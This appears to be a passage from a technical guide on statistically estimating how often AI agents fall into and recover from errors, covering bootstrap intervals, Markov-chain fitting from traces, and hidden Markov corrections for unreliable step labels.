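The intervals so far are calculated as if every step were an independent draw from the same probabilities. But steps belong to runs of particular tasks, and errors are much harder to repair in some tasks than in others. A *bootstrap* can allow for this by drawing 300 runs at random from the original 300, with replacement, so that some runs appear several times and others not at all. It then adds up the counts, recalculates the rates, and repeats this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form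 the interval. Resampling individual steps would treat the steps of one run as unrelated and usually make the interval too narrow.

If several runs share a task, it is usually better to resample tasks, keeping each task's runs together. Suppose the invented agent's 300 runs consist of ten attempts at each of 30 tasks, and its recovery rate varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 0.08. If the tasks contribute about equally to the steps in error, the choice of tasks adds a variance of 0.08²/30 = 0.00021 to the 0.00016 from the steps. The interval widens from ±0.025 to about ±0.038. Ten times as many runs on the same tasks would only narrow it to ±0.030, whereas 300 runs on 300 different tasks would give about ±0.026. Somebody who cares only about those 30 tasks can keep them fixed and resample the runs within each, but most people want to know how the agent will do on other tasks.

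*Measuring the Unmeasurable* suggests a quick way to check for differences between tasks using only pass/fail results. With a success rate of 2/3, three independent attempts at a task would all succeed 30% of the time. If all three succeed on a much larger share of tasks, the attempts are not independent draws from one chain. The check can miss differences in recovery that leave the success rates equal, so a bootstrap over tasks is still worth doing.

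### Any set of labels can reproduce the pass rate

A fitted chain's success rate will match the observed one whether or not the labels are any good, so comparing the two doesn't test the labels. For the invented agent, the fitted rates give a success rate of 2/3, which matches the 200 successes in 300 runs.

To see why, take any set of complete runs and any labels. For each state *i*, let *n<sub>i</sub>* be the number of steps spent there, *b<sub>i</sub>* the number of runs that started there, *c<sub>ij</sub>* the number of moves from *i* to *j*, and *w<sub>i</sub>* the number of moves from *i* to success. Every step in state *j* is either the start of a run or the result of a move into *j*, so

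$$n_j=b_j+\sum_i c_{ij}.$$

The fitted probabilities are *q<sub>ij</sub>* = *c<sub>ij</sub>*/*n<sub>i</sub>*, so *c<sub>ij</sub>* can be replaced by *n<sub>i</sub>q<sub>ij</sub>*. Writing *n* and *b* as row vectors and *Q* for the matrix of fitted probabilities,

$$n=b+nQ,\qquad\text{so}\qquad n=b(I-Q)^{-1}.$$

The right-hand side is the number of steps that the fitted chain expects in each state if its runs start where the real ones did. (The inverse exists because every run ended, so the fitted chain can reach an end from every state.) The expected steps therefore equal the observed steps. Each step in state *i* leads to success with fitted probability *w<sub>i</sub>*/*n<sub>i</sub>*, and the expected number of successes is

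$$\sum_i n_i\times\frac{w_i}{n_i}=\sum_i w_i,$$

which is exactly the number observed. Call this the *flow-balance identity*. Nothing in the proof requires the labels to be correct or the runs to satisfy the Markov assumption. The average run length also matches automatically, because the total number of steps does.

Labels chosen by coin flips show how little the match is worth. If a labeller tosses a coin for each of the 6,000 steps in the example, the expected counts are:

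| Coin-flip label | Steps | Stays | Moves to the other label | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On track | 3,000 | 1,425 | 1,425 | 100 | 50 |
| In error | 3,000 | 1,425 | 1,425 | 100 | 50 |

Both estimated rates are 1,425/3,000 = 0.475, compared with true values of 0.06 and 0.20. The coin-flip chain still succeeds in two thirds of runs, as the agent does, because success is twice as likely per step as failure from either state. The error shows only when someone uses the rates, for example to predict the effect of a change to the agent. Halving the true onset rate would raise the agent's success rate from 67% to 80%, but halving the onset rate in the coin-flip chain would leave its success rate at 67%.

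Checking the chain's predicted pass rate against runs held out from the fit isn't a much better test. The chain reproduces the pass rate of the runs it was fitted to, so its prediction will be about as close to the held-out pass rate as the fitted runs' pass rate is.

The identity is exact only when the counts are unsmoothed and every run is complete. For example, if nine of the invented agent's runs have exactly average counts and six of them succeed, adding one fake count per destination lowers the fitted success rate from 66.7% to 64.4%. Runs cut off by a step budget also break the identity. Neither a perfect match nor a small mismatch caused by smoothing or cut-off runs is evidence about whether the labels are correct.

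Biostatistics has a closely related result for the *Aalen–Johansen estimator*, which calculates a separate matrix of moves between states for each moment and multiplies the matrices together. If nobody leaves the study early, the estimator reproduces the observed share of patients in each state at every moment, whether or not the Markov assumption holds. Mao (2026), in *Aalen-Johansen as an augmented IPCW estimator*, explains why the shares remain trustworthy under independent censoring. In every sample, the estimator equals a weighted average over the patients whose state is known, plus a correction based on the Markov model. The weights account for patients who dropped out, and the correction averages out to zero in large samples even if the Markov model is wrong.

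This protection covers the shares of patients in each state, known as *state occupation probabilities*, but not the probabilities of later moves between states, known as *transition probabilities*. *Non‐Markov Nonparametric Estimation of Complex Multistate Outcomes After Hematopoietic Stem Cell Transplantation* makes the same distinction and recommends other estimators for transition probabilities. An agent study could therefore correctly estimate that 8% of runs are in error at step 20 and still be wrong about how likely those runs are to recover.

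### TraceToChain

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (April 2026) automates count-based estimation with a pipeline called TraceToChain, which doesn't need a labeller. The pipeline describes each step by a list of numbers, based either on simple features such as the tool used, a retry flag and an error code, or on the output of a language model that encodes the agent's reasoning. Ward clustering then groups similar steps by repeatedly merging the two groups whose union least increases the variation within groups. The pipeline treats each group as a state and chooses the number of groups using a silhouette score, which measures how much closer steps are to their own group than to the nearest other one.

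The pipeline counts the moves between these states and the moves to success and failure, then smooths the estimates by adding one to each count. It reports Dirichlet intervals and a bootstrap over whole traces, which assigns each step to the nearest original group so that a state means the same thing in every resample. For chains covering seven agent frameworks, the median width of the Dirichlet intervals was about 0.11, and the widest was 0.34. In one framework, the estimated chance of moving from the "retry" state directly to success was 0.034, with an interval from 0.004 to 0.092. Those figures are consistent with one success in about 50 visits, which would give an estimate of 0.02 without smoothing.

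The pipeline then tests the chain's fit in two ways. First, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the number of steps in successful runs with the distribution the chain predicts. Second, the pipeline compares the chain with a second-order chain, in which the next state depends on the last two states instead of one, using the *Akaike information criterion* (AIC). This score improves as a model fits the data better and worsens with each extra parameter. The pipeline accepts the chain only if the first test finds no significant difference and the simpler chain has the better AIC.

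A simulation shows why the test needs both the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test and the AIC comparison. The combined test accepted all 30 sets of traces generated from a known first-order chain. For 15 sets generated from a second-order chain, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test rejected none, while the AIC comparison rejected every one by a wide margin. A model can evidently match the number of steps runs take to succeed even when it is wrong about how they get there.

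The main validation generated 400 traces for each of the seven frameworks from a known absorbing chain, with noisy features and about 5% of the traces cut off. TraceToChain fitted a chain to half of the traces and predicted the share of runs that would have succeeded by each step up to step 50. On the other half, the largest gap between the predicted and actual shares ranged from 0.018 to 0.053, depending on the framework. This is about as close a match as the test could show, because the success rates of two sets of 200 runs typically differ by about 0.05 through chance alone if the agent succeeds half the time.

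However, the traces came from a Markov chain, so the result shows that the pipeline can recover a chain when one exists. It provides little evidence about whether real agents behave like one. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* makes the same point and leaves runs from real benchmarks, such as SWE-bench for software repairs, to future work.

Its states are kinds of activity, so they also don't show whether the work contains a mistake. An agent may retry a correct step because a server was briefly unavailable, or keep calling tools for 50 steps after booking the wrong hotel. Moves into and out of "retry" therefore can't be counted as error onsets and recoveries.

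The same fit test would be of little use for checking the on-track and in-error labels in the invented example. It is harder to pass than a comparison of pass rates, because the flow-balance identity doesn't fix when the successes occur. But with enough runs to remove chance variation, the chain fitted to coin-flip labels still predicts the share of runs that have succeeded by each step to within 0.018 of the true share. Coin-flip labels would normally pass the AIC comparison too, since each flip is independent of the others. Checking the labels requires examining them directly, for example by having a second person label some of the traces.

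### Automata learned from real traces

*Your Agent Has a Genome* (2026) also uses activities as states, and counts a real agent's moves between planning, exploring, executing and verifying in 347 tasks. An execution step led to another execution step 68.0% of the time and to verification only 2.1% of the time, which the paper describes as the agent's most significant structural weakness. The per-step figure somewhat exaggerates the problem, because execution steps come in stretches of about three. Around 7% of those stretches led directly to verification, which is still low.

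Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, worked on a much larger scale, with twelve public datasets of 184 to 8,337 traces each. They turned each message into an activity, such as searching, editing or calling a particular tool, and made the most recent activity the state. The result is an *automaton*, a map of which activities can follow which, with 7 to 43 states depending on the dataset. Unlike TraceToChain, the method needs no clustering, but someone has to write rules for each dataset that turn messages into activities.

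Cho and colleagues' results illustrate why a model should have few states. The error in a state's estimated probabilities shrinks with the square root of the number of visits, so splitting the same steps among more states makes each state's estimates less precise. They measured how well different models predicted the next activity, in bits, where lower is better. Averaged over five datasets, a model that ignored the current state scored 2.44 and their automaton scored 0.93. RPNI, an older algorithm that produced hundreds or tens of thousands of states, scored 3.40, worse than ignoring the state. Adding a longer history of activities to the model improved the best score to 0.73, so the latest activity doesn't capture everything useful about the past.

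Cho and colleagues also estimated how many traces it takes to find every possible move. If each of the 51 moves in their SWE-agent dataset of coding runs appears in at least 1% of traces, 693 independent traces are enough to observe all of them with 95% probability. Dependence between traces raised the required number by about 11% on average. Estimating a move's probability takes many more traces than observing it once. To keep the automaton simple, they drop a move that occurs only once in the dataset, unless it is the only way out of its state. This would be risky with error labels, because the dropped move might be the only recovery in the data.

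The automata contain information about failure even though nobody labelled the errors. A classifier predicted which runs would fail from features such as how often a run visited each state and how surprising its moves were. Its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random failing run as riskier than a random passing one, was between 0.77 and 0.94 on the eight datasets of real runs. A simpler monitor raised alarms on SWE-agent runs when they were 32% complete on average. Of the runs it flagged, 85.9% failed, but so did 84.3% of all runs in that dataset, so the alarm added very little information.

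These predictions don't show when an error began or whether the agent repaired it. On tau2-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, the automata built from successful and failed runs had the same states and moves and differed only in their frequencies. A labeller could combine the two approaches by splitting each activity into two states, such as "editing while on track" and "editing while in error". The counts would then show which activities tend to precede an onset and which lead to recovery. This would double the number of states, and the few steps that agents spend in error would be spread across the in-error half. For the invented agent with 25 activities, each in-error state would have an average of 40 steps and eight recoveries.

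## Correcting for wrong error labels

Estimates of onset and recovery rates depend on labels, and labellers make mistakes even when the protocol is clear. A labeller's *sensitivity* is the share of in-error steps that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of on-track steps that it leaves unflagged. Suppose the labeller of the invented agent's 300 runs has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, and that its mistakes are independent of each other. Then 5,550 of the 6,000 labels (92.5%) are right, and the labeller flags 17.5% of the steps, close to the 16.7% that are actually in error. But the onset rate calculated from these labels is 0.112 instead of the true 0.06, and the recovery rate is 0.458 instead of the true 0.20.

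### How a few wrong labels distort the rates

The rates suffer so much because they come from pairs of consecutive steps. An unflagged step followed by a flagged one looks like an onset, and the reverse looks like a recovery. Two on-track steps in a row, for example, look like an onset if the labeller is right about the first and wrong about the second, which has a probability of 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. There are 4,500 such pairs, so they produce about 214 false onsets. The same calculation for all four types of pair gives these expected counts:

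| True pair | Number | Look like an onset | Look like a recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| On track, on track | 4,500 | 213.75 | 213.75 |
| On track, in error | 300 | 228 | 3 |
| In error, on track | 200 | 2 | 152 |
| In error, in error | 700 | 112 | 112 |
| Total | 5,700 | 555.75 | 480.75 |

The other 300 steps are the last in their runs. Dividing the totals by the 4,950 unflagged and 1,050 flagged steps gives 0.112 and 0.458. Fewer than half of the apparent onsets and fewer than a third of the apparent recoveries are real. The average error seems to last 1.8 steps instead of 3.3, and the agent seems to recover from 84% of its errors instead of 67%.

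Most of the bias in the estimated onset rate comes from false alarms, because the agent spends most of its time on track. The estimate would be 0.105 with perfect sensitivity and a specificity of 0.95, but 0.068 with perfect specificity and a sensitivity of 0.80. False alarms alone would raise the estimated recovery rate to 0.32, and missed errors alone would raise it to 0.34. The bias is worst for agents that rarely make errors. If an agent never made one, this labeller's flags would still give an estimated onset rate of about 0.05 and an estimated recovery rate of about 0.9.

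Because of the flow-balance identity, the pass rate gives no warning of any of this.

### Working back from the pair counts

If we know the sensitivity and specificity, we can undo the damage by solving for the true pairs. The labels give four counts: 4,184 pairs with no flag, 556 apparent onsets, 481 apparent recoveries and 479 pairs with two flags. Each is a weighted sum of the four true counts, with weights that depend only on the labeller. Let *C* be the matrix of true pair counts, *Y* the matrix of observed ones, and *E* the *label-error matrix*, which has a row for each true condition and a column for each label:

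$$E=\begin{pmatrix}0.95&0.05\\0.20&0.80\end{pmatrix},\qquad Y=E^{\mathsf T}CE,\qquad C=(E^{\mathsf T})^{-1}\,Y\,E^{-1}.$$

The solution is 4,500, 300, 200 and 700, as it should be. The inverse exists unless sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, in which case the labels carry no information about the true condition.

The corrected rates are only as accurate as the sensitivity and specificity used to compute them. Wrongly assuming a specificity of 0.97 gives an onset rate of 0.083 and a recovery rate of 0.27. Wrongly assuming a sensitivity of 0.88 gives an onset rate of 0.065 and a recovery rate of 0.27. An error of two percentage points in the specificity therefore distorts the recovery rate about as much as an error of eight points in the sensitivity.

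This method can also produce negative counts in a small batch, and it ignores everything beyond adjacent pairs. It therefore doesn't use the fact that a lone flag in a long unflagged stretch is much more likely to be a false alarm than a flag in a row of five.

### The misclassification hidden Markov model

A hidden Markov model corrects for wrong labels using the whole trace. It combines the transition matrix for the true states with the label-error matrix, and assumes that each label depends only on the true state at that step. The end of the run needs no labeller because the log records whether the run passed. Williams, Storlie and colleagues (2018), in *A Bayesian Approach to Multi-State Hidden Markov Models*, similarly treat death as the one state that doctors always record correctly.

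If we knew the true path, the probability of a trace would be a simple product of transition and label probabilities. Since we don't, we have to add up that product over every possible path, and a 30-step trace has more than a billion of them. The *forward recursion* gets the same sum with a few multiplications per step. It carries two numbers along the trace: *a<sub>t</sub>*, the probability of seeing the labels up to step *t* and being on track at that step, and *b<sub>t</sub>*, the same for being in error. For the invented agent,

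$$a_{t+1}=(0.90\,a_t+0.20\,b_t)\times P(\text{label}\mid\text{on track}),$$

$$b_{t+1}=(0.06\,a_t+0.70\,b_t)\times P(\text{label}\mid\text{in error}).$$

Take a run of three steps that ends in success, with a flag on the second step only. It starts on track, so the calculation goes as follows:

| Step | Label | On track (*a*) | In error (*b*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unflagged | 1 × 0.95 = 0.95 | 0 |
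| 2 | Flagged | 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.0428 | 0.95 × 0.06 × 0.80 = 0.0456 |
| 3 | Unflagged | (0.0428 × 0.90 + 0.0456 × 0.20) × 0.95 = 0.0452 | (0.0428 × 0.06 + 0.0456 × 0.70) × 0.20 = 0.0069 |

The agent can succeed only from the on-track state, with probability 0.04, so the likelihood of this trace is 0.0452 × 0.04 = 0.0018. Kendall, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond time-homogeneity for continuous-time multistate Markov models*, write the recursion as a product of matrices. In the notation used here, that is

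$$L=\pi\,D_1\,Q\,D_2\,Q\,D_3\,r,$$

where π = (1, 0) is the starting state, *Q* holds the moves between on track and in error, each *D* is a diagonal matrix with the probabilities of the observed label, and *r* holds the probabilities of the observed ending. The likelihood of a batch is the product over its runs.

The method can handle an unlabelled step by setting its *D* to the identity matrix. Kendall's group does this in a study of sleeping mice, which divides the recordings into five-second periods and treats a period's label as missing if the period contains more than one sleep label. An agent study could do the same with steps on which its labellers can't agree, or label only some of the steps to save money. But leaving out the difficult steps can bias the estimates if those steps are wrong more often than the rest.

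### Fitting the model and decoding a trace

The *expectation–maximisation* (EM) algorithm fits the model by repeating the previous section's counting with fractional counts. It starts with a guess at the rates and uses it to calculate the probability of each true state and each move, given all the labels in the trace and how the run ended. This calculation uses the forward recursion and a matching recursion that runs backward from the end.

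The three-step trace ended in success, so the agent must have taken one of two paths. It was either on track throughout (probability 0.00146) or in error at step 2 (0.00035). The flag therefore marks a real error with probability 0.00035/0.00181 = 19%. A simple count would record one onset and one recovery, while the algorithm records 0.19 of each, with 0.19 steps in error and 2.81 on track. It adds up these fractions over all runs, divides to get new rates, and repeats with the new rates until they settle. No round can lower the likelihood, but the algorithm can stop at a local maximum that isn't the highest, so it is wise to run it from several starting guesses.

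The alternative is to give the likelihood to a general-purpose numerical optimiser, as the standard medical software does. Bayesian fitting is a third option, and it is useful here because we can use the prior distribution to include what is known about the labeller from other evidence. Williams and colleagues needed priors for all 81 parameters of their model. For now, we assume that the labeller's sensitivity and specificity come from a separate source. Whether the same labels can determine both the agent's rates and the labeller's mistakes is a question of identifiability.

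The same calculations *decode* a trace, meaning they infer its likely true states. How strongly a flag indicates a real error depends on what comes after it. When the labeller flags step 2, the chance that the agent is in error at that step is 0.0456/(0.0428 + 0.0456) = 52%. That chance falls to 19% once step 3 is unflagged and the run succeeds. If the run had failed after the same three labels, the chance would be 93%, because in the example a run can fail only from the error state. With two flags in a row before the unflagged step and the success, the chance of at least one real error is 77%.

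The *Viterbi algorithm* finds the single most likely path through a trace. This helps show a developer where to look, but it is a poor way to count errors. The most likely path for the three-step trace is on track throughout, so we would count zero errors in every trace like it, although about one in five contains an error.

The model can combine the flag with other signals from the log. Suppose the command at step 2 also returned a type of error message that is eight times as common when the agent is in error as when it is on track. Multiplying the odds by eight raises the chance of a real error from 19% to about 65%. This calculation is valid only if the message and the flag are independent given the true state. If the labeller flagged the step because of the message, multiplying by eight counts the same evidence twice.

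### What medical studies contribute

These methods come from studies of patients whose tests are unreliable. In *Markov Chains with Measurement Error*, Satten and Longini (1996) followed the progress of HIV through counts of CD4 cells, the immune cells that the virus destroys. They grouped the counts into stages, but the counts are noisy and vary over short periods, so a patient can seem to change stage when the disease hasn't changed. Jackson and colleagues (2003) used a hidden Markov model for misclassified stages of disease, and Bureau, Shiboski and Hughes (2003) published *Applications of continuous time hidden Markov models to the study of misclassified disease outcomes*. The method became easy to use with msm, an R package that Jackson (2011) describes in *Multi-State Models for Panel Data*.

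Most of these models use continuous time, but *Hidden mover‐stayer model for disease progression* (Albert and Cheung, 2021) uses discrete time, which is closer to an agent's steps. Its model of cervical precancer combines three diagnostic tests, any of which can be wrong.

The heart-transplant data that come with msm are a good example of the method. They cover 622 patients whom doctors examined about once a year for a disease of the arteries that often follows a transplant. The doctors graded the disease as absent, mild or moderate, or severe. Kendall and colleagues allow each grade to be mistaken for a neighbouring one, which requires four error probabilities. They also assume, as earlier analyses did, that the disease never improves. Under that assumption, any recorded improvement must be a labelling mistake, which makes mistakes much easier to separate from real changes. Agents do recover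 from errors, so an analyst can't assume that an error flag was wrong just because it later disappears.

Williams and colleagues applied a larger model to dementia, using data from 4,742 people in the Mayo Clinic Study of Aging. The model has seven states, including death. Visits were about 15 months apart, and roughly half of the participants had brain scans. The model's parameters include the probability of wrongly diagnosing dementia (1 minus the specificity) and the probability of missing it (1 minus the sensitivity).

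Before fitting the real data, they tested the method on simulated heart-transplant patients, whose true rates they knew. In 100 data sets of 2,000 patients each, their Bayesian estimates and those from msm were very similar. They then delayed the first examination of three quarters of the patients by about five years and removed anyone who died before it, which left 1,686 patients per data set on average. Some of msm's estimated rates were clearly too low, because the patients who deteriorated fastest were missing from the data. The estimates were sound again once the starting probabilities accounted for everyone enrolled having survived that long. An agent study would have the same problem if it labelled only runs that reached, say, step 20, or only the later part of each run.

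### Finding out how often the labeller is wrong

The most direct way to measure sensitivity and specificity is to have an expert re-read some of the traces, including steps that were not flagged. Re-reading only the flagged steps takes less time because there are fewer of them, but it shows only how many flags are false, not how many errors were missed.

Suppose the expert checks 200 flagged and 200 unflagged steps of the invented agent, chosen at random. About 48 of the flags will turn out to be false, and about eight of the unflagged steps will be in error. Weighting the two groups by their sizes gives the correct sensitivity, 0.80, and specificity, 0.95. But the sensitivity estimate depends on those eight steps, and by chance it could fall between about 0.70 and 0.93. The specificity estimate is much more precise, with a range of 0.94 to 0.96. The expert also has to read each trace from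 the beginning, since a step can look fine by itself while an earlier mistake remains uncorrected, so it makes sense to sample whole runs. These should be runs of the agent under study, because a labeller may be better at reading one agent than another.

Another approach is to plant errors in correct traces, so that the location of each error is certain, and see whether the labeller finds them. In *ParaRecover*, Guan, Yin and Shen (2026) built a benchmark of 10,626 instances partly this way. They inserted 14 types of error into correct traces of agents that call several tools in parallel, and added traces with errors the agents had made themselves.

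Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones, which can bias the estimate of a labeller's sensitivity. When GPT-4o-mini diagnosed errors from the latest round, Guan's team scored its reasoning at 57 out of 100 for wrong parameters and 32 for redundant tool calls. The stronger DeepSeek-V4-flash scored 84 and 69. These scores measure the quality of a diagnosis, not the share of errors a labeller would catch, but they suggest that this share depends heavily on the type of error. If a labeller catches 95% of bad parameters and 65% of bad plans, its sensitivity will be 0.80 on a test with equal numbers of each, but 0.71 on an agent whose errors are four fifths bad plans.

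GPT-4o-mini also did worse when errors had spread over several rounds (49 instead of 57 for wrong parameters). A planted error that the labeller sees immediately may therefore be a poor test of whether it would notice the same error 20 steps later.

The last approach needs no expert. In 1979, Dawid and Skene showed how to use the EM algorithm to estimate the error rates of several observers from their disagreements alone. The algorithm starts with a guess at the true labels, such as the majority vote, and uses it to estimate each labeller's sensitivity and specificity. It then uses those estimates to improve the guess, giving more weight to reliable labellers, and repeats both calculations until the results stop changing. With three labellers as good as the one in the example, a step flagged by two of them has a 92% probability of being in error, and a step flagged by only one has a 12% probability.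 On isolated steps, the method needs at least three labellers. In a hidden Markov model, their labels enter as separate factors in *D*.

Measuring agreement between two labellers cannot replace these methods, because pairs that make different kinds of mistakes can have the same Cohen's kappa. Two independent labellers with the example's accuracy would agree on 87% of steps, for a kappa of 0.54. Kappa would be the same for a pair that never missed an error but wrongly flagged 12% of on-track steps, or a pair that never flagged an on-track step but missed 41% of the steps in error.

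All of this also assumes that the labellers make their mistakes independently. Two language models may well make the same mistakes. If both miss the same fifth of the errors and agree on everything else, the Dawid–Skene method will estimate that their labels are nearly perfect. It is safer to include a person or a program, such as a test suite, among the labellers.

### When a mistake lasts for several steps

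The hidden Markov model assumes that missing an error at one step doesn't make a labeller more likely to miss it at the next. This seems unlikely for many errors. A labeller who didn't notice that the agent booked the wrong hotel at step 12 has no particular reason to notice it at step 13. Rafi, Ahasanuzzaman and colleagues (2026), in *FALAT*, point out that the steps after an early mistake may be sensible responses to a situation that is already wrong. A labeller who checks only whether a trace is internally consistent can then miss the whole error spell.

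If label mistakes persist in this way, correcting for them can make the estimates less accurate than leaving the labels uncorrected. For example, a labeller might raise no false alarms but miss one in five of the invented agent's error spells entirely. The sensitivity is still 0.80. The labels contain 240 spells, 800 steps in error and 160 recoveries, so the uncorrected recovery rate is 160/800 = 0.20, which is correct. The uncorrected onset rate is 240/5,200 = 0.046, which is somewhat low.

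With a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 1, the pair-count correction gives 0.025 for both rates, so the estimated recovery rate is an eighth of its true value. The correction assumes independent misses, which would leave gaps in the middle of spells. It therefore attributes 140 of the 160 recoveries to such gaps, although there are none. Estimates from a hidden Markov model with the same fixed label-error matrix will be biased in the same direction.

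Re-read traces provide a simple check of whether the labeller's mistakes are independent. If they are, then among in-error steps that directly follow another in-error step, the labeller should flag about the same share whether it flagged or missed the previous step. For the labeller above, the share would be 100% after a flagged step and zero after a missed one.

When the labeller's mistakes persist from step to step, the usual remedy is to make that persistence part of the hidden state. We can split "in error" into a visible and an invisible state, with each new error staying in one or the other until the agent repairs it. The labeller flags nearly every step of a visible error and almost no step of an invisible one. On-track stretches that look wrong, such as a deliberate detour, can have their own state too. The forward recursion works as before with more states, but we have to estimate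 the share of invisible errors by re-reading logs, since the labels don't reveal them. Naranjo, Lesaffre and Pérez (2022), in *A mixed hidden Markov model for multivariate monotone disease processes*, take a related approach to tooth decay in children. Their hidden state is a continuous measure instead of a yes or no, and they assume that the examiners' mistakes are independent only given that measure, so a borderline case can be hard to classify at every visit.

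Asking a language model to judge each step in a separate session prevents it from copying its previous answer. This doesn't help with errors the model can't recognise in any session.

### When the labeller knows how the run ended

Hindsight can also make label errors depend on whether the run failed. Suppose the labeller looks harder for errors in failed runs, with a sensitivity of 0.88 and a specificity of 0.90 in those runs and 0.70 and 0.975 in successful ones. The averages across all the invented agent's steps are still 0.80 and 0.95, but correcting the pair counts with them gives an onset rate of 0.054 and a recovery rate of 0.17. The bias is moderate here and would grow with the difference between the two groups of runs.

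Such labels cause a further problem in a hidden Markov model, which already uses the outcome. In the three-step trace, the ending alone changed the chance of a real error from 19% to 93%. If the labeller also used the ending, the model would count that evidence twice.

If the labeller has already seen the outcomes, the expert can re-read a sample of both passed and failed runs without seeing them, and the model can use a separate label-error matrix for each group. This roughly doubles the re-reading, because each group needs enough in-error steps to estimate the labeller's sensitivity in that group.

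### How accurate language-model labellers are

Language models now do much of the labelling, so it would be useful to know their sensitivity and specificity. Most recent studies instead measure how often a model finds the one step that caused a run to fail.

Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTRX*, collected 170 failed runs and had annotators mark the *critical failure* in each, meaning the earliest failure from which the agent didn't recover. Their system derives rules from the tool descriptions, any written policy and the trace itself, such as a rule that the number of products the agent reports must match the number the tool returned. It checks every step against the rules. A language model, GPT-5 in the main experiments, then reads the trace and the list of violations and names the critical step. The table gives the share of runs in which it named exactly the right one:

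| Source of the runs | Runs | Median steps | GPT-5 alone | Best AgentRx setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench (retail customer service) | 39 | 36 | 29.9% | 42.7% |
| Flash (cloud incidents) | 42 | 3 | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| Magentic-One (web and files) | 44 | 33 | 32.6% | 36.4% |
| Other multi-agent systems | 45 | 10 | 51.9% | 61.5% |

Flash's figure is high largely because its traces are short, and a random guess among three steps would be right a third of the time. The best setting also differs from row to row, so the last column slightly overstates performance.

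Barke and colleagues compared writing the rules step by step, from only the part of the trace seen so far, with writing them all at once from the full trace. Their detailed results are more mixed than their claim that the step-by-step version was consistently better. On Magentic-One, the full trace gave the best exact accuracy (36.4% against 35.6%), while the step-by-step version was clearly ahead on the other multi-agent systems (61.5% against 55.6% for the best settings). Both versions involve hindsight, because the model that makes the final decision has access to the whole run and to the fact that the run failed.

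Rafi and colleagues tested their system, FALAT, on Who&When, the collection of failed runs that Wang and colleagues also used. It has 126 runs from automatically generated teams of agents and 58 from hand-built ones. FALAT first describes how the task should go, without looking at the intermediate steps. It then finds the steps that depart from this description, rules out those that only result from an earlier mistake, and judges whether correcting each remaining step would have made the run succeed. This last judgment also comes from a language model, and nobody reruns the agent with the step corrected to check it.

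FALAT identified the exact error step in up to 46.0% of the generated runs and 29.1% of the hand-built ones, depending on the underlying model. Simply showing the trace to Claude Sonnet 4 gave 38.8% and 18.9%. Counting answers within five steps as correct raised FALAT's best result on the hand-built runs to 53.4%. There were only 58 hand-built runs, so the 29.1% has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points.

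Some of the apparent mistakes may arise because the human labels sometimes mark an error that the agents later repaired, as Wang and colleagues found. Barke and colleagues describe another such run, which failed only later because of an invented file path. A labeller who named the later step would be counted wrong on this benchmark, though that answer would be correct under AgentRx's definition.

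None of these percentages can be used as a sensitivity. Suppose the last 15 steps of a failed run are all errors. A labeller who misses the first two and flags the other 13 has a sensitivity of 13/15 = 87% on this run, but an exact-step accuracy of zero. A labeller who flags only the first of the 15 has an exact-step accuracy of 100% and a sensitivity of 7%. The benchmarks also can't be used to estimate specificity, because they contain no successful runs and labellers have to identify only one step in each failed run. FALAT also discards repaired errors, which are needed to calculate a recovery rate.

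The agreement figures are no more suitable. In the AgentRx study, three annotators independently labelled 30 of the runs, with an average kappa of 0.89. Kappa measures how consistently people use the labels, and sensitivity and specificity cannot be calculated from it alone. In ParaRecover, a language model scored the quality of an agent's diagnosis and new plan as 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of 13 criteria. Its scores matched human scores 80.7% of the time, on 400 instances per criterion, but this isn't the share of flags that were correct. Guan and colleagues also refined the model's instructions against the human scores, so agreement may be lower on new material.

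AgentRx's annotations are more useful here than its headline accuracy, because the annotators marked every failure they could find, including those the agent recovered from, before choosing the critical step. They marked 295 failures in the 44 Magentic-One runs alone. Running a labeller over these runs would show what share of the marked failures it catches. That share wouldn't be a sensitivity for the two-condition model, because the marks show where something went wrong but not how long it stayed wrong. The human labels that Fan and colleagues collected for every step come closer to providing one, and they also cover successful runs. Their exception for independent subtasks would need correcting first.

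For a particular agent and labeller, re-reading runs is probably the quickest way to estimate the labeller's sensitivity and specificity. Barke and colleagues' annotators spent 20 to 24 minutes per run. At that speed, reading 50 of the invented agent's runs would take about 18 hours and cover about 833 on-track steps and 167 in error. If the labeller's mistakes were independent, this would give the specificity to within about 0.015 and the sensitivity to within 0.06. If the labeller tends to miss whole error spells, the effective sample size for sensitivity is closer to the 50 or so spells in those runs than to the 167 steps, and the sensitivity would be uncertain by about 0.11.

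## Dating errors that are noticed late

A labeller who correctly finds an error in a run can still date its start too late. Suppose an agent breaks a configuration file at step 5, and the first test to expose the damage runs at step 8. A labeller who flags the run only from step 8 onwards misses the error at steps 5 to 7. If the agent had repaired the file at step 7, the labeller would have missed the error entirely. A correction for random mistakes in the flags doesn't fix this, because the missed steps are always the first ones.

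Three dates matter for each error. The *onset* is the step at which the work goes wrong, the *notice* is the first step at which the error shows, and the *recovery* is the step at which the error is gone. (The recognition step in ReInBench is a notice by the agent itself.) If a check at step 4 finds the work correct and a check at step 8 finds an error, the onset is *interval-censored*, meaning it happened at step 5, 6, 7 or 8, but we don't know which. The interval has to start at a step that somebody verified as correct. A stretch of steps without error messages isn't enough, since many errors produce none for a long time.

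### How late errors show in coding agents

In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) measured these delays in agents that work through a command line. They collected runs on Terminal-Bench, a set of 240 tasks, from seven models in each of three scaffolds. To compare the 21 combinations fairly, they kept 89 tasks, which left 610 successful runs and 1,184 failed ones, with more than 63,000 steps in total. The models include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, so the results describe an older generation of agents.

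The annotators marked up to three steps in each failed run: the decisive error, *lock-in* (the point after which the agent made no successful correction) and the first visible sign of the error in the log, such as a failing command. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, then two people read every failed run and decided the final labels. They agreed closely on the three steps (a weighted kappa of at least 0.94), though working from a draft may have increased their agreement.

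| Event in failed runs | Median step |
|---|---|
| Decisive error | 7 |
| Lock-in | about 12 |
| First visible sign | about 16 |
| End of the run | 27 |

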